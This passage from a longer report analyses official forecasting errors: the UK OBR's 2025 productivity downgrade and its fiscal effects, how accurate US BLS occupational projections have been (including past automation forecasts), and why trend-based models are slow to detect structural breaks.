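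Britain's productivity slowdown was partly financial, because the financial crisis caused a deep recession and finance had been one of the more productive industries. Weaker trade growth and the end of the information technology boom also contributed. Other G7 countries faced the same changes in trade and technology but slowed less, and Britain's additional slowdown is still unexplained.

The new figure matches a simple calculation that Christensen and Thwaites had made a month earlier. They took 2.2 percent as the average for the decade before the crisis and 0.5 percent for the decade after it, then gave the later decade a weight of 70 percent:

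0.3 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.0 percent

The OBR did not say that it used this formula, but the match shows how sensitive the result is to the weight given to each decade. Equal weights would have produced about 1.35 percent.

### The cost to the public finances

Before the downgrade, Christensen and Thwaites estimated that cutting forecast productivity growth by 0.2 points would worsen the public finances by £14 billion in 2029–30, the year the government's fiscal rule applied. Adding two pence in the pound to the basic rate of income tax would raise about as much. After four years of growth 0.2 points slower, productivity would be 0.8 percent lower. If growth stayed low, the shortfall in the public finances would widen by about £4 billion in each later year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reached a similar estimate of roughly £7 billion for each 0.1 points, according to City AM's *Make the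 OBR boring again*.

The actual cut was 0.3 points, and the OBR calculated that this alone could have lowered tax revenue by around £16 billion. That is less than the think tanks' figures would suggest, perhaps because the OBR's figure counts only revenue, whereas the £14 billion covers the balance between revenue and day-to-day spending.

The OBR raised its revenue forecast for 2029–30 by £16 billion before counting any new tax measures. It expected higher inflation and a shift in national income from profits to wages, which raises revenue because the government collects around 40 percent of labor income in tax, compared with about 17 percent of corporate profits. The statistics office had also revised past GDP upward, and this higher starting level meant that the OBR's forecast of the economy's size in 2029 barely changed. Forecast public spending rose by more than revenue, so forecast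 borrowing increased by £6 billion before counting any new government decisions.

Anyone who judged the productivity forecast by the deficit would therefore have missed the downgrade. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (June 2026) shows the same problem in actual results. The government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25, but the OBR had forecast £85 billion two years earlier and £87 billion one year earlier. The report attributes most of the difference to higher spending, after a surge in energy prices raised inflation and interest rates and a new government increased departmental budgets. Expensive energy may also have weakened productivity, but the OBR says that effect is hard to separate from the others. A typical borrowing forecast made four years ahead is off by £54 billion, more than three times the revenue effect of the 2025 downgrade.

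### Too late, or at the wrong moment?

Christensen and Thwaites thought the downgrade was overdue. Outside the pandemic, productivity growth had not averaged more than 1 percent over any five-year period since 2008, and the years before the financial crisis were becoming less relevant as a guide. They based their case for a cut on these long-standing trends, even though the newest data had improved.

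That improvement depended on the data used. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5 percent in the year to mid-2025, but they relied on a household survey that had too few respondents and overstated employment growth. Christensen and Thwaites counted workers from tax records instead and found that productivity rose by 1.6 percent. The two measures differ by 2.1 percentage points, seven times the revision under debate, so a single year's figures could not have settled that debate.

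The Institute for Public Policy Research, a center-left think tank, argued in *Navigating in the fog* that a downgrade was premature because recent data were in line with the OBR's existing forecast, the Bank of England expected a stronger recovery, and the government's new industrial policy might raise productivity. It also warned that a downgrade would force damaging tax rises or spending cuts on uncertain evidence. Another analysis, in City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway*, accepted a cut of no more than 0.1 points.

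IPPR's point about tax rises is a reason for a government to respond carefully to a forecast, or to design fiscal rules that react less to small revisions, but it has no bearing on how fast productivity will grow. If the OBR had kept its old assumption to avoid the consequences, it would have published a figure it no longer believed. The data argument was more relevant, but the OBR looked at a wider set of measures and reached a different conclusion. Even the alternative estimates that corrected for the survey's problems showed productivity growing no faster between 2023 and 2025 than in the 2010s.

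The case that the cut came too late is stronger. The OBR's own history lists five other forecasts in which it lowered cumulative productivity growth by at least as much as it did in 2025. Revisions that nearly always go the same way suggest systematic bias, because a forecaster who used all the available evidence each time would revise upward about as often as downward. *Make the OBR boring again* defends the agency's record as no worse than those of the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but adds that the OBR has tended to be among the more optimistic forecasters.

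Both that article and Christensen and Thwaites argue that the OBR should make the decision more predictable. The article favors an agreed method over expert judgment, and Christensen and Thwaites suggest that the OBR publish an annual review before it starts each detailed forecast. A regular review would make long delays less likely, but the OBR would still have to decide how much weight to put on each decade.

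Even after the downgrade, the OBR's assumption of 1.0 percent productivity growth is at the top of the range of outside forecasts for Britain and about double the average of the past 15 years. The OBR estimates that if productivity instead continues to grow by 0.5 percent a year, the government's forecast surplus of £22 billion on day-to-day spending in 2029–30 will become a deficit of £6 billion. If growth rises to 1.5 percent, it estimates a surplus of £59 billion.

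## US labor agency projections of occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) derives projections for roughly 800 occupations from a projection of the whole economy. It has usually been right about which broad groups of occupations would grow or shrink, but it has often misjudged by how much. Its detailed projections have been only slightly more accurate than assuming that every occupation keeps its share of jobs. It has both overestimated and underestimated total employment, mainly because of recessions and recoveries, so these errors are weak evidence about technology.

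### From population to occupations

BLS works down from the whole economy to single occupations, and says its basic method has stayed largely the same since the late 1970s. Analysts take the Census Bureau's population projections and multiply the number of people in each demographic group by a participation rate, the share of the group that has a job or is looking for one. They project these rates by extending past trends, which causes errors when a trend changes. In 1989 BLS projected that 82.4 percent of women aged 25 to 34 would be in the labor force in 2000, up from 72.7 percent in 1988. The actual figure was 76.3 percent, according to *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005). The projection of the total labor force was still within 0.2 million of the actual 140.9 million, because the Census Bureau had underestimated the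 population, which offset the error in participation rates.

BLS puts the labor force projection into a model of the whole economy and itself sets the growth of output and labor productivity in that model. Because the projections assume full employment, the final projected year is always near the peak of a business cycle.

Next, analysts divide total output among the goods and services that consumers, businesses and governments will buy. They use an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, to convert these purchases into output for about 300 industries. A car sale, for example, adds to the output of steelmakers as well as carmakers. Analysts then use statistical equations to estimate how many hours of work each industry will need, based on its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that represents technological change. They divide these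 hours by average hours per worker to get the number of jobs.

The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using staffing patterns:

Occupation employment = sum over industries of (staffing share × industry employment)

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, illustrates this with an economy of two industries, manufacturing and services, which each employ half of all workers. Production workers hold half of the jobs in manufacturing and none in services. If the economy has 1,000 jobs, the number of production workers is:

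(0.5 × 500) + (0 × 500) = 250

If manufacturing shrinks to 200 jobs while services grow to 800, the number of production workers drops to 100, even though neither industry has changed how it works. If manufacturers also buy robots that reduce production workers' share of their jobs to 40 percent, the number drops to 80.

### Where a new technology enters

According to BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, a new technology can affect the projections by changing how many workers an industry needs for a given output, which occupations those workers belong to, or both.

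At the industry step, the time trend automatically carries forward the average effect of past technology. Analysts compare the resulting productivity growth with each industry's history and may adjust projected employment where they expect the industry to depart from that history.

Projections of staffing shares, meaning each occupation's share of an industry's jobs, depend more on judgment. BLS economists read articles, interview experts, and study past data and other organizations' projections to decide whether a share will rise or fall, and by how much. They look for changes in what the industry produces, who employs the people doing a task, how productive those people are, and whether a different occupation or a machine will take over the task. The shares in each industry must add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers others. BLS generally adjusts for a new technology only when it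 finds convincing evidence, and it treats AI the same way as earlier technologies.

In the projections it published in 1981, BLS held most staffing shares (each occupation's share of an industry's jobs) constant, because for most states and industries it had only one round of data from a new survey of occupations. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared the projections with employment in 1989. BLS had projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 percent of job growth from 1978 to 1990, but they accounted for 52 percent of growth up to 1989. It had projected 34 percent for machine operators, laborers, farm laborers and service workers, but the actual figure was 9 percent. Holding shares constant had preserved the job mix of the late 1970s. Some analysts used the projections to predict a shift toward less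 skilled work.

### The 2014–24 projections

In April 2026, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compared the agency's 2014–24 projections with what happened. Average growth across occupations was 12.9 percent, about twice the projected 6.5 percent. The agency had the direction right for 86 percent of occupational groups. This was only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major groups, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of them grew.

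A stricter test compares each occupation's projected and actual share of total employment, which removes the error in overall growth. Across all detailed occupations, the differences added up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for a naive model that assumed unchanged shares. The table compares this result with two earlier evaluations. Stekler and Thomas reported half the sum of the differences, so their figures are doubled here.

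| Projections | BLS error, in points | Naive model error, in points | BLS error as a share of naive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 91% |
| 2008–18 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 93% |
| 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 93% |

BLS has changed how it matches old occupation codes to new ones, so the size of its errors is hard to compare between periods. Its margin over the naive model is easier to compare, and has stayed at 7 to 9 percent. Rosenthal (1999), who ran the BLS projections office, had already concluded in *The quality of BLS projections* that the agency projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

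The naive model's error for a major group equals the actual change in that group's share, so comparing it with BLS's error shows how much of the change BLS anticipated. The share of healthcare practitioners and technicians changed by 0.55 percentage points, and BLS missed by 0.04. The share of office and administrative support workers fell by 2.07 points and BLS missed by 1.44, so it anticipated less than a third of the decline. The share of managers changed by 2.11 points and BLS missed by 2.17, slightly worse than if it had projected no change.

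### Recession, recovery and pandemic

BLS attributes its underestimate of total growth to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and to the later pandemic. Its annual figures fit the first explanation better, because by 2019, before the pandemic began, employment had already passed the projection for the whole decade. Employment rose 8.2 percent, from 150.4 million in 2014 to 162.8 million in 2019. It then dropped to 153.5 million in 2020 and recovered to 170.0 million by 2024.

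The previous error, for 2008–18, was in the opposite direction. BLS projected average growth of 10.1 percent, and the actual figure was 6.7 percent. BLS made that projection during the recession and expected a recovery of normal length, but the recovery took unusually long. The errors of +3.4 and −6.4 points do not suggest a systematic bias in projections of total employment, although two overlapping decades are not much evidence. BLS did not evaluate the labor force or macroeconomic steps for 2014–24, according to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*, so its published results do not show which step caused the larger error.

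Technology and the business cycle are harder to separate within industries. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* found that the agency projected the right direction of change for 69 percent of major sectors. Its largest percentage underestimate was for transportation and warehousing, which it expected to employ 4.8 million people in 2024 but which employed 6.7 million. The pandemic pushed shoppers toward home delivery, but BLS had underestimated this kind of work before then. For 2008 to 2018, it projected that jobs for laborers who move freight and stock would decline by 0.8 percent, but they grew by 27.5 percent. BLS thinks the growth of online shopping may have been the reason. If so, the agency missed a case in which new technology created jobs.

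### Why the Cleveland Fed's results look worse

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland helps run a career website that displays BLS projections. Its August 2026 paper, *Estimating Occupational Employment*, tests how well those projections work for jobseekers. The paper covers 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 16,398 combinations of state and occupation. The average absolute error was 28.2 percentage points, while average growth was 8.3 percent. The correlation between projected and actual growth was 0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The projections correctly predicted the direction of change only about 60 percent of the time.

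The difference arises mainly because the study applied BLS's national growth rates to individual states. BLS makes no state projections, and a national rate cannot reflect an employer's move from Ohio to Texas. But projections by the states' own agencies had an average error of 28.5 points, so local knowledge did not help much. Growth rates are also erratic when an occupation employs few people. One new hospital in a small state can double the number of people in a specialized occupation there and barely change the national total. Survey estimates for such small groups are less precise, so some of the measured error is probably noise.

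Combining occupations also hides errors, because an occupation that grows faster than projected can offset one that grows more slowly. Atalay compared BLS projections with national outcomes for about 100 broader occupations and found a correlation of about 0.5 for the 2010s, roughly twice the Cleveland Fed's. Combining occupations also raises the 86 percent figure for direction. The Cleveland Fed attributes the increase over earlier evaluations to the new way of matching codes, which sometimes merges several occupations.

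The two evaluations differ less on the size of the errors than on their direction. If an occupation has 2 percent of all jobs and BLS projected 1.6 percent, the difference of 0.4 points is 20 percent of its actual share. The sum of these differences over all occupations equals the average percentage error, weighted by number of jobs. BLS's own evaluation found a sum of 19.6 points, so its projections missed an occupation's share by about a fifth on average, a large error even at the national level. The Cleveland Fed's figure of 28.2 points is not much higher, and it also includes the error in overall growth.

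Older evaluations found a similar spread of errors. For 1988 to 2000, BLS sorted 338 occupations into growth categories ranging from decline to growth much faster than average. BLS reports that 87 were in the projected category and another 100 were one category away. Twelve were five categories away, meaning they declined when BLS had projected growth much faster than average, or the reverse. Stekler and Thomas report that only 6 of the 20 occupations BLS expected to grow fastest were among the actual top 20.

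### Does BLS understate change?

Heppner (2024) argues in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has understated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. Atalay's figures are consistent with this, since actual growth rates varied a little more than twice as widely as projected ones in both the 2000s and the 2010s.

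Doubling every change that BLS projected for the 2010s would have made the projections less accurate, raising the average squared error by about a quarter. Atalay also estimated that each extra point of projected growth came with an average of 0.94 points of extra actual growth in 2000–10 and 1.08 points in 2010–19, very close to one for one. When BLS projected that an occupation's share of the workforce would rise by 10 percent, the share rose by 11 or 12 percent on average, but individual results varied widely.

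The two findings are compatible because BLS can foresee only part of what will happen. Its projections captured 26 percent of the variation in occupations' growth in the 2010s and 16 percent in the 2000s. A forecaster with that much information should project smaller changes than the ones that occur, since most large changes are surprises. But BLS publishes a single number for each occupation, so a reader who sees projected growth of 5 percent cannot tell that a 20 percent decline would not be unusual.

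For the same reason, anyone who picks out the occupations that changed most will find that BLS underestimated the changes. The best-known cases help explain what went wrong, but their errors are larger than average.

### Telemarketers, data scientists and photo processing

BLS missed a decline in telemarketing jobs that was already under way. The number of telemarketers fell by 37 percent from 1999 to 2009. BLS projected a decline of 11 percent for 2008 to 2018, and the actual decline was 51 percent. In 2010 it projected growth of 7 percent over the next decade, but employment fell by almost half. BLS attributes the decline mostly to "do not call" lists, which are regulatory, and caller ID, an older technology that lets people ignore the phone, rather than to automated calling.

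By contrast, BLS underestimated growth in the number of data scientists. Heppner reports that it grew by 553 percent, whereas BLS had projected 23 percent despite early signs of demand. Some of the increase may come from statisticians and programmers who took a new job title. But Atalay found that BLS had also underestimated growth in the broader group of mathematical science occupations, so relabeling is unlikely to explain all of it.

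BLS partly succeeded in projecting the decline in employment of photographic process workers, who develop and print film. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, a 2025 paper by BLS economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, describes how the agency handled the arrival of digital cameras. In 2004, the occupation peaked at 86,300 jobs, and employment data did not yet show a decline. BLS nevertheless adjusted its model, because digital cameras were already replacing film cameras and it was clear how people would use them. It projected a decline of 24 percent by 2014, but employment fell 67 percent, to 28,800 jobs. The analysts anticipated a decline that they could not have projected by extending the past trend, but they expected it to be much slower.

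BLS's caution worked better for truck drivers. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace them. BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay any effect, and left its model unchanged. Machovec and colleagues report that the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The Cleveland Fed found that even BLS's projections were well below actual growth in every state it studied.

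### Would extending past trends work better?

The case of telemarketers suggests that projections could be improved by simply assuming that each occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it did before. That assumption would have been more accurate than BLS's projection for computer programmers, whose number fell by 30 percent from 1999 to 2009. BLS projected a further decline of only 3 percent from 2008 to 2018, but the actual decline was 41 percent.

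Bishop and Carter tested this remedy on the 1980s. They took the trend in each major occupational group's share of jobs from 1972 to 1980 and extended it to 1989. The average error was 6.5 percent, about half the 13.3 percent error in BLS's 1981 projections. But neither method predicted the slowdown in clerical jobs that followed the arrival of the personal computer. Businesses had bought only 600,000 small computers by 1980, so the earlier trend reflected almost none of their effect.

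In later tests, BLS projections were more accurate than extrapolations of past trends. Stekler and Thomas found that, for major occupational groups from 1988 to 2000, extending the changes of the previous 12 years produced more than twice BLS's error and was also less accurate than assuming no change. In the Cleveland Fed's study, a rule that extended growth from 2009 to 2014 had an average error of 34.7 points and almost no correlation with later growth. Those five years were a poor guide because they began in a deep recession, but a forecaster in 2014 would have faced the same problem.

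Extending past trends can fail, as it would have for loan officers. Their number grew by 49 percent from 1999 to 2009, then fell by 4 percent from 2008 to 2018. BLS had projected 10 percent growth for the later period, which was wrong but much closer than another 49 percent would have been. Extending trends was clearly better than holding staffing shares constant in the 1980s, but the evidence since then gives little reason to think it would beat BLS's current mix of data and judgment.

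### The estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

Critics who expected much faster change than BLS have also been wrong. The most influential estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. With advice from machine learning experts, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used the traits that distinguished the two groups, such as how much a job required persuasion, originality or caring for others, to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Office, production and transportation jobs came out as high-risk, and teaching and healthcare jobs as low-risk.

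In 2022 BLS published a review of 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had described as threatened. BLS had projected that their combined employment would grow 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018. It grew 7.5 percent, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent growth in total employment. Employment of fast food and counter workers, whom some writers expected burger-making robots to replace, grew 30 percent.

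The projection for the total was close because errors in opposite directions largely offset each other. Ten of the occupations were exposed mainly to newer robots and AI, and they grew by 13.9 percent instead of the 8.7 percent BLS projected. The others, which older kinds of computing had already affected, grew by 2.7 percent instead of the projected 7.1 percent. The comparison ends in 2018, before AI systems could write useful text and computer code, so it is not conclusive evidence of how more capable systems will affect employment.

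BLS's article treats the 47 percent figure as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by that much over 20 years. This is not quite fair to Frey and Osborne, because a job that machines could do may survive because of cost or law, and lower prices may increase demand for the work. But many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses, and past data gave good reason to doubt that forecast. A 47 percent loss over 20 years requires a decline of more than 25 percent per decade. Occupations that shrank by at least 25 percent per decade from 1999 to 2018 accounted for only 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

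Frey and Osborne's work was more successful as a ranking of occupations. Atalay found that their probabilities explained 18.5 percent of the variation in growth between occupations from 2010 to 2019, compared with 25.6 percent for BLS's projections and 33.9 percent for the two together. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those that Frey and Osborne considered certain to be automatable grew about 16 points less over the nine years than those they considered completely safe. BLS had apparently given too little weight to some traits that make work easy to automate. However, Atalay chose the best weights for combining the two forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so combining them would probably help less in a future decade.

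## Why models fitted to the past fail after a break

Most of the official methods described so far estimate a normal rate from past data and let the projection settle at that rate. This works well until the normal rate changes. The projections then miss in the same direction year after year, by amounts that can be predicted with simple arithmetic. Forecasters are only partly to blame, because yearly data are so noisy that, by the same arithmetic, a modest shift can take decades to confirm.

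### The pull of the old average

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry use the term "location shift" for a lasting change in the average of a series. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, their work in the late 1990s showed that forecasts from equilibrium-correction models fail after such shifts. These models, which include most standard statistical models of an economy, assume that a variable returns to its long-run level after a disturbance.

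Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, reduce the agency's large model to a single equation that behaves in the same way. In terms of the long-run average, μ, it is:

growth this year = μ + ρ × (growth last year − μ) + random error

Here ρ is the share of last year's deviation that carries over into this year. A forecast made h years ahead is therefore μ + ρ^h × (latest growth − μ), which gets closer to μ as h rises. If the true average has moved to μ* and the forecaster still uses μ, the expected error is:

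(μ − μ*) × (1 − ρ^h)

Suppose British productivity growth has dropped from 2.1 to 0.5 percent a year, and ρ is 0.5. Starting from a year of 0.5 percent growth, the model forecasts 1.3 percent for the first year, 1.7 percent for the second and just over 2 percent for the fifth. If growth stays at 0.5 percent, those forecasts are too high by 0.8, 1.2 and nearly 1.6 percentage points. A year later the forecaster starts again from 0.5 percent and gets the same rising curve, as in the OBR's successive forecasts.

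If growth had fallen to 0.5 percent because of one bad year, that rising curve would have been the best available forecast. The equation produces the same forecast in both cases because both start from the same growth rate. An error in ρ matters much less, since a forecast that starts near the average stays there whatever ρ is.

The same reasoning applies to trend lines, such as the rise in women's labor force participation that BLS extended too far in 1989. It applies less well to the IEA's flat solar projections, which came from assumptions about policy and feasible growth, not from a past average.

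### How slowly a long average responds

Suppose productivity growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, roughly what happened in the United States in the late 1990s. Three years later, a 20-year average still contains 17 years of the old growth rate:

(17 × 1.5 + 3 × 3) / 20 = 1.725 percent

The estimate has risen by only 0.225 percentage points, or 15 percent of the actual change. A five-year forecast based on the estimate of 1.725 percent would put output per hour about 6 percent too low in its final year.

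### How many years it takes to detect a shift

Forecasters put up with this delay because growth in any single year reveals little about the trend. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n years has a standard error of σ/√n. A common rule of thumb takes a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. For a shift of size δ, the expected difference reaches that threshold when:

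δ = 2σ/√n, so n = (2σ/δ)²

The table uses a σ of 1.2 percentage points. The formula gives only an even chance of detection, because random variation will leave the measured difference below the threshold about half the time. Reaching an 80 percent chance of detection takes roughly twice as long.

| Shift in growth, in points | Years until the expected difference reaches two standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of detection |
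|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 129 |

The three American productivity breaks since the 1970s each shifted growth by more than a percentage point, so forecasters could hope to confirm them within a decade. In 2025 the OBR cut its forecast for British productivity growth by 0.3 points. If British productivity is about as noisy as American, forecasters could not tell within a working lifetime, from yearly growth figures alone, whether that cut was right.

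These waiting times are optimistic because the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break and the exact old average, and that noise is independent from year to year. In practice, a forecaster has to test many possible dates, and some will look like breaks by chance, so the threshold must be higher. The old average is also an estimate, and if it comes from 20 years of data, its standard error is so large that a half-point shift can never be expected to reach the threshold, however many new years accumulate. And because good and bad years tend to come in runs, ten years of data contain less information than ten independent observations.

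Data revisions add a further delay. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004 working paper; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2007) reconstructed the figures available to American economists each January. In January 1997, the data showed that output per hour had grown by 0.7 percent in 1996, but two years later that figure had been revised to 2.5 percent. The revision was larger than the shift that forecasters were trying to detect. Productivity growth appeared to have slowed in the data available in early 1997, and no statistical method could have detected a speedup in them.

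Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether productivity growth has changed. Edge and colleagues ran a standard test for a single break in productivity growth at nonfarm businesses. If growth had not changed, a result as strong as theirs would occur about 10 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff. For all businesses, including farms, the figure was about 1 percent. A test for one break is not ideal for a period with a slowdown and then a speedup, but the gap between the two results shows how much such evidence can depend on the choice of data.

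### How fast American forecasters learned

Edge and colleagues also collected the long-run productivity forecasts that economists published each winter, and compared them with a mechanical rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The number λ is called the gain. The main version uses 0.115, so a year in which growth is 1 point above the estimate raises the estimate by about a tenth of a point. This rule, a simple Kalman filter, is the best one if the trend drifts randomly by a small amount each year. A gain of 0.115 is right if the typical yearly drift is about an eighth of the typical yearly noise.

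The table shows estimates of long-run growth in output per hour, in percent a year, from CBO, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the rule, which uses only the data available at each date.

| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
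| Rule with a gain of 0.115 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Rule with a gain of 0.219 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The slower rule follows the published forecasts closely, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. Economists outside government revised their estimates at a similar pace. In 1997 Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon estimated 1.85 percent in 1999, 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, concludes from such rapid revisions that long-run growth shifts often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

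The 1970s were similar. The Council's estimate fell from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, so the Council took about five years after the break to recognize the full slowdown.

A run of revisions in the same direction therefore does not prove that official forecasters were biased, because after a single break even an ideal learner revises in the same direction for years. This defense is limited by the weak evidence for any particular gain; one estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90 percent range that includes zero. The rule also assumes that the trend drifts in many small steps. If the trend instead stays fixed for decades and then jumps, a better rule would mostly ignore small surprises and react strongly to a run of large ones.

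The defense doesn't fully account for the OBR's forecasts either. If British productivity growth had dropped cleanly from 2.1 to 0.5 percent after 2007, the rule with a gain of 0.115 would have put trend growth at about 1.1 percent in early 2016 and 0.7 percent in early 2025. The OBR's forecasts on those dates had growth rising to 2 percent and about 1.25 percent. The right gain for Britain may be different, but noise alone probably doesn't explain why the agency took so long to lower its forecasts.

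Slow recognition may also make a break harder to see. Edge and colleagues built a model economy in which companies and households learn at the same pace as forecasters. When productivity growth rises permanently, people at first think the rise is temporary, and hours, investment and output climb for years. If they recognized the change at once, hours and investment would initially fall. A forecaster in the learning economy therefore sees a boom, which experience suggests will end.

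### Faster methods and their false alarms

The obvious remedy is to give recent years more weight. The next table applies several weighting rules to the earlier jump from 1.5 to 3 percent, again with σ at 1.2 points. It also shows how often each rule would be wrong by a full point if there had been no jump.

| Method | Rise in the estimate after three years, in points | Chance of a full-point error with no break |
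|---|---|---|
| 20-year average | 0.23 | under 0.1% |
| Gain of 0.115 | 0.46 | under 0.1% |
| Gain of 0.219 | 0.79 | 2% |
| 5-year average | 0.90 | 6% |
| 2-year average | 1.50 | 24% |

A gain of 0.115 responds twice as fast as the 20-year average over three years and is only slightly noisier, because it reduces the weight on old years gradually. Responding even faster adds much more noise. A forecaster who used a two-year average, for example, would announce a false change of at least a point about a quarter of the time.

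In the American record, updating quickly both helped and hurt. The faster rule, with a gain of 0.219, lowered its estimate of trend growth to 1.3 percent by January 1975, barely a year into the slowdown. But the estimate rose back to 1.9 percent in 1977, and in the next episode it fell to 0.8 percent in 1997, just as growth was speeding up. Even the more cautious CBO cut its estimate from 2.7 to 2.2 percent after the 2001 recession, although productivity kept growing rapidly until 2005.

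Forecasters can also keep their model and adjust its output. With an intercept correction, they add the model's latest error to its future forecasts. In the British example, the model forecasts growth of 1.3 percent and actual growth is 0.5 percent, so the forecaster subtracts 0.8 points from the equation every year. The forecast then stays at 0.5 percent at every horizon, which is correct. But suppose there was no break and growth fell 1.2 points short of 2.1 percent by chance. With ρ at 0.5, subtracting 1.2 points every year would lower the long-run forecast by 2.4 points, enough to imply that productivity would eventually shrink.

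Hendry later proposed a related fix, which *Forecasting* describes as differencing the equilibrium-correction mechanism. The forecaster rewrites the model in terms of changes, which removes the fixed long-run average from the equation. The forecast then starts from recent values instead of returning to an old level. Like an intercept correction, it therefore adapts quickly but also picks up recent noise.

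A run of bad forecasts doesn't prove that a break has occurred. Statisticians can test for forecast failure by comparing a model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. But errors also grow when the economy becomes more volatile, and *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey of such tests, warns that a detected failure does not necessarily mean forecasters should abandon the model.

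### A test on British productivity

In *Smooth Robust Multi-Horizon Forecasts*, Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022) tried to keep the speed of these methods while reducing the noise. They treat a naive forecast, such as "growth will stay where it is", as an estimate of the long-run average based on very little data. Averaging several such estimates makes the result steadier. Their "smooth random walk" uses the previous two years of data and allows for changes in the series that carry over from one quarter to the next.

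They compared the smooth random walk with the OBR's productivity forecasts from one quarter to five years ahead. Between 2010 and early 2020, the smooth random walk had substantially smaller root mean square errors for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead. In 2026 Castle and colleagues extended the test to the third quarter of 2025. They also corrected the first version's use of revised figures for hours worked, which forecasters could not have had at the time. Over the longer period, the two sets of forecasts were about equally accurate up to roughly ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the smooth random walk was increasingly more accurate.

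The gain is largest at the end of the forecast, where the OBR's productivity assumption most affects whether a chancellor meets the fiscal rules. The longer period also includes the pandemic, which may be why the advantage now begins five quarters later. Huge but temporary shocks like this make methods based on recent data less accurate.

This test covers one variable in one country, and the method's designers ran it. More importantly, the OBR's first forecasts date from 2010, after the break, and growth never returned to its old rate, so any method that ignored the pre-crisis average would have done well. A period in which growth recovered would have favored the OBR. Only a test covering many countries and quiet decades could measure how often the method produces false alarms.

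In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026), Castle, Hendry and Martinez argue that forecasters can add their method quickly, without re-estimating a system of equations. They attribute much of the error to the OBR's model, which the Treasury first built in the 1970s. But the trend that the forecasts return to is largely a judgment by the committee that runs the OBR, so a new model would help only if the committee revised that judgment in response to it.

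In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), David Miles, a member of that committee, defended waiting for clearer evidence before each cut to trend growth, particularly because the OBR's forecasts affect government budgets in a way that private ones do not. Waiting reduces false alarms, but the figure kept in the meantime is also a forecast and needs evidence too. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would depend even more heavily on the assumed trend.

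### Why none of these methods gives a warning

By the end of 1996, American productivity had been growing by about 1.5 percent a year for more than two decades, so a 20-year average, a five-year average and a smooth random walk would all have given roughly the same forecast. The break began the next year. Each method would have missed it by about the same amount at first, because the data before a break look the same whether or not one is coming. The methods differ only in how quickly their forecasts adjust afterward.

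Methods that adapt quickly to new data can even increase the forecast error after the next break. If growth is taken as 1.5 percent a year up to 1996 and 3 percent from 1997 to 2005, a five-year average at the end of 2005 would have given a forecast of 3 percent, and a 20-year average about 2.2 percent. Growth then dropped to 1.4 percent, so the error from the five-year average would have been twice as large as the error from the 20-year average.

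Evidence of a coming break has to come from outside the series being forecast. CBO points out that productivity shifts usually result from changes in investment, education and innovation, which are hard to forecast and become easy to identify only several years later. Sometimes the evidence is available earlier. BLS analysts saw digital cameras replacing film before the number of photographic process workers had begun to fall. They could infer from this that the number would fall, but not how steeply.

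## Rules and incentives that hold official forecasts to the old trend

Noisy data affect everyone who forecasts from the same figures. Official forecasters also follow rules about which laws to assume, how many forecast paths to publish and how much evidence justifies a change. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but most can also make forecasters slower to recognize a break in the trend. Asking whether a private forecaster with the same data would make the same error helps separate institutional causes from statistical ones.

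### Assuming that policy will not change

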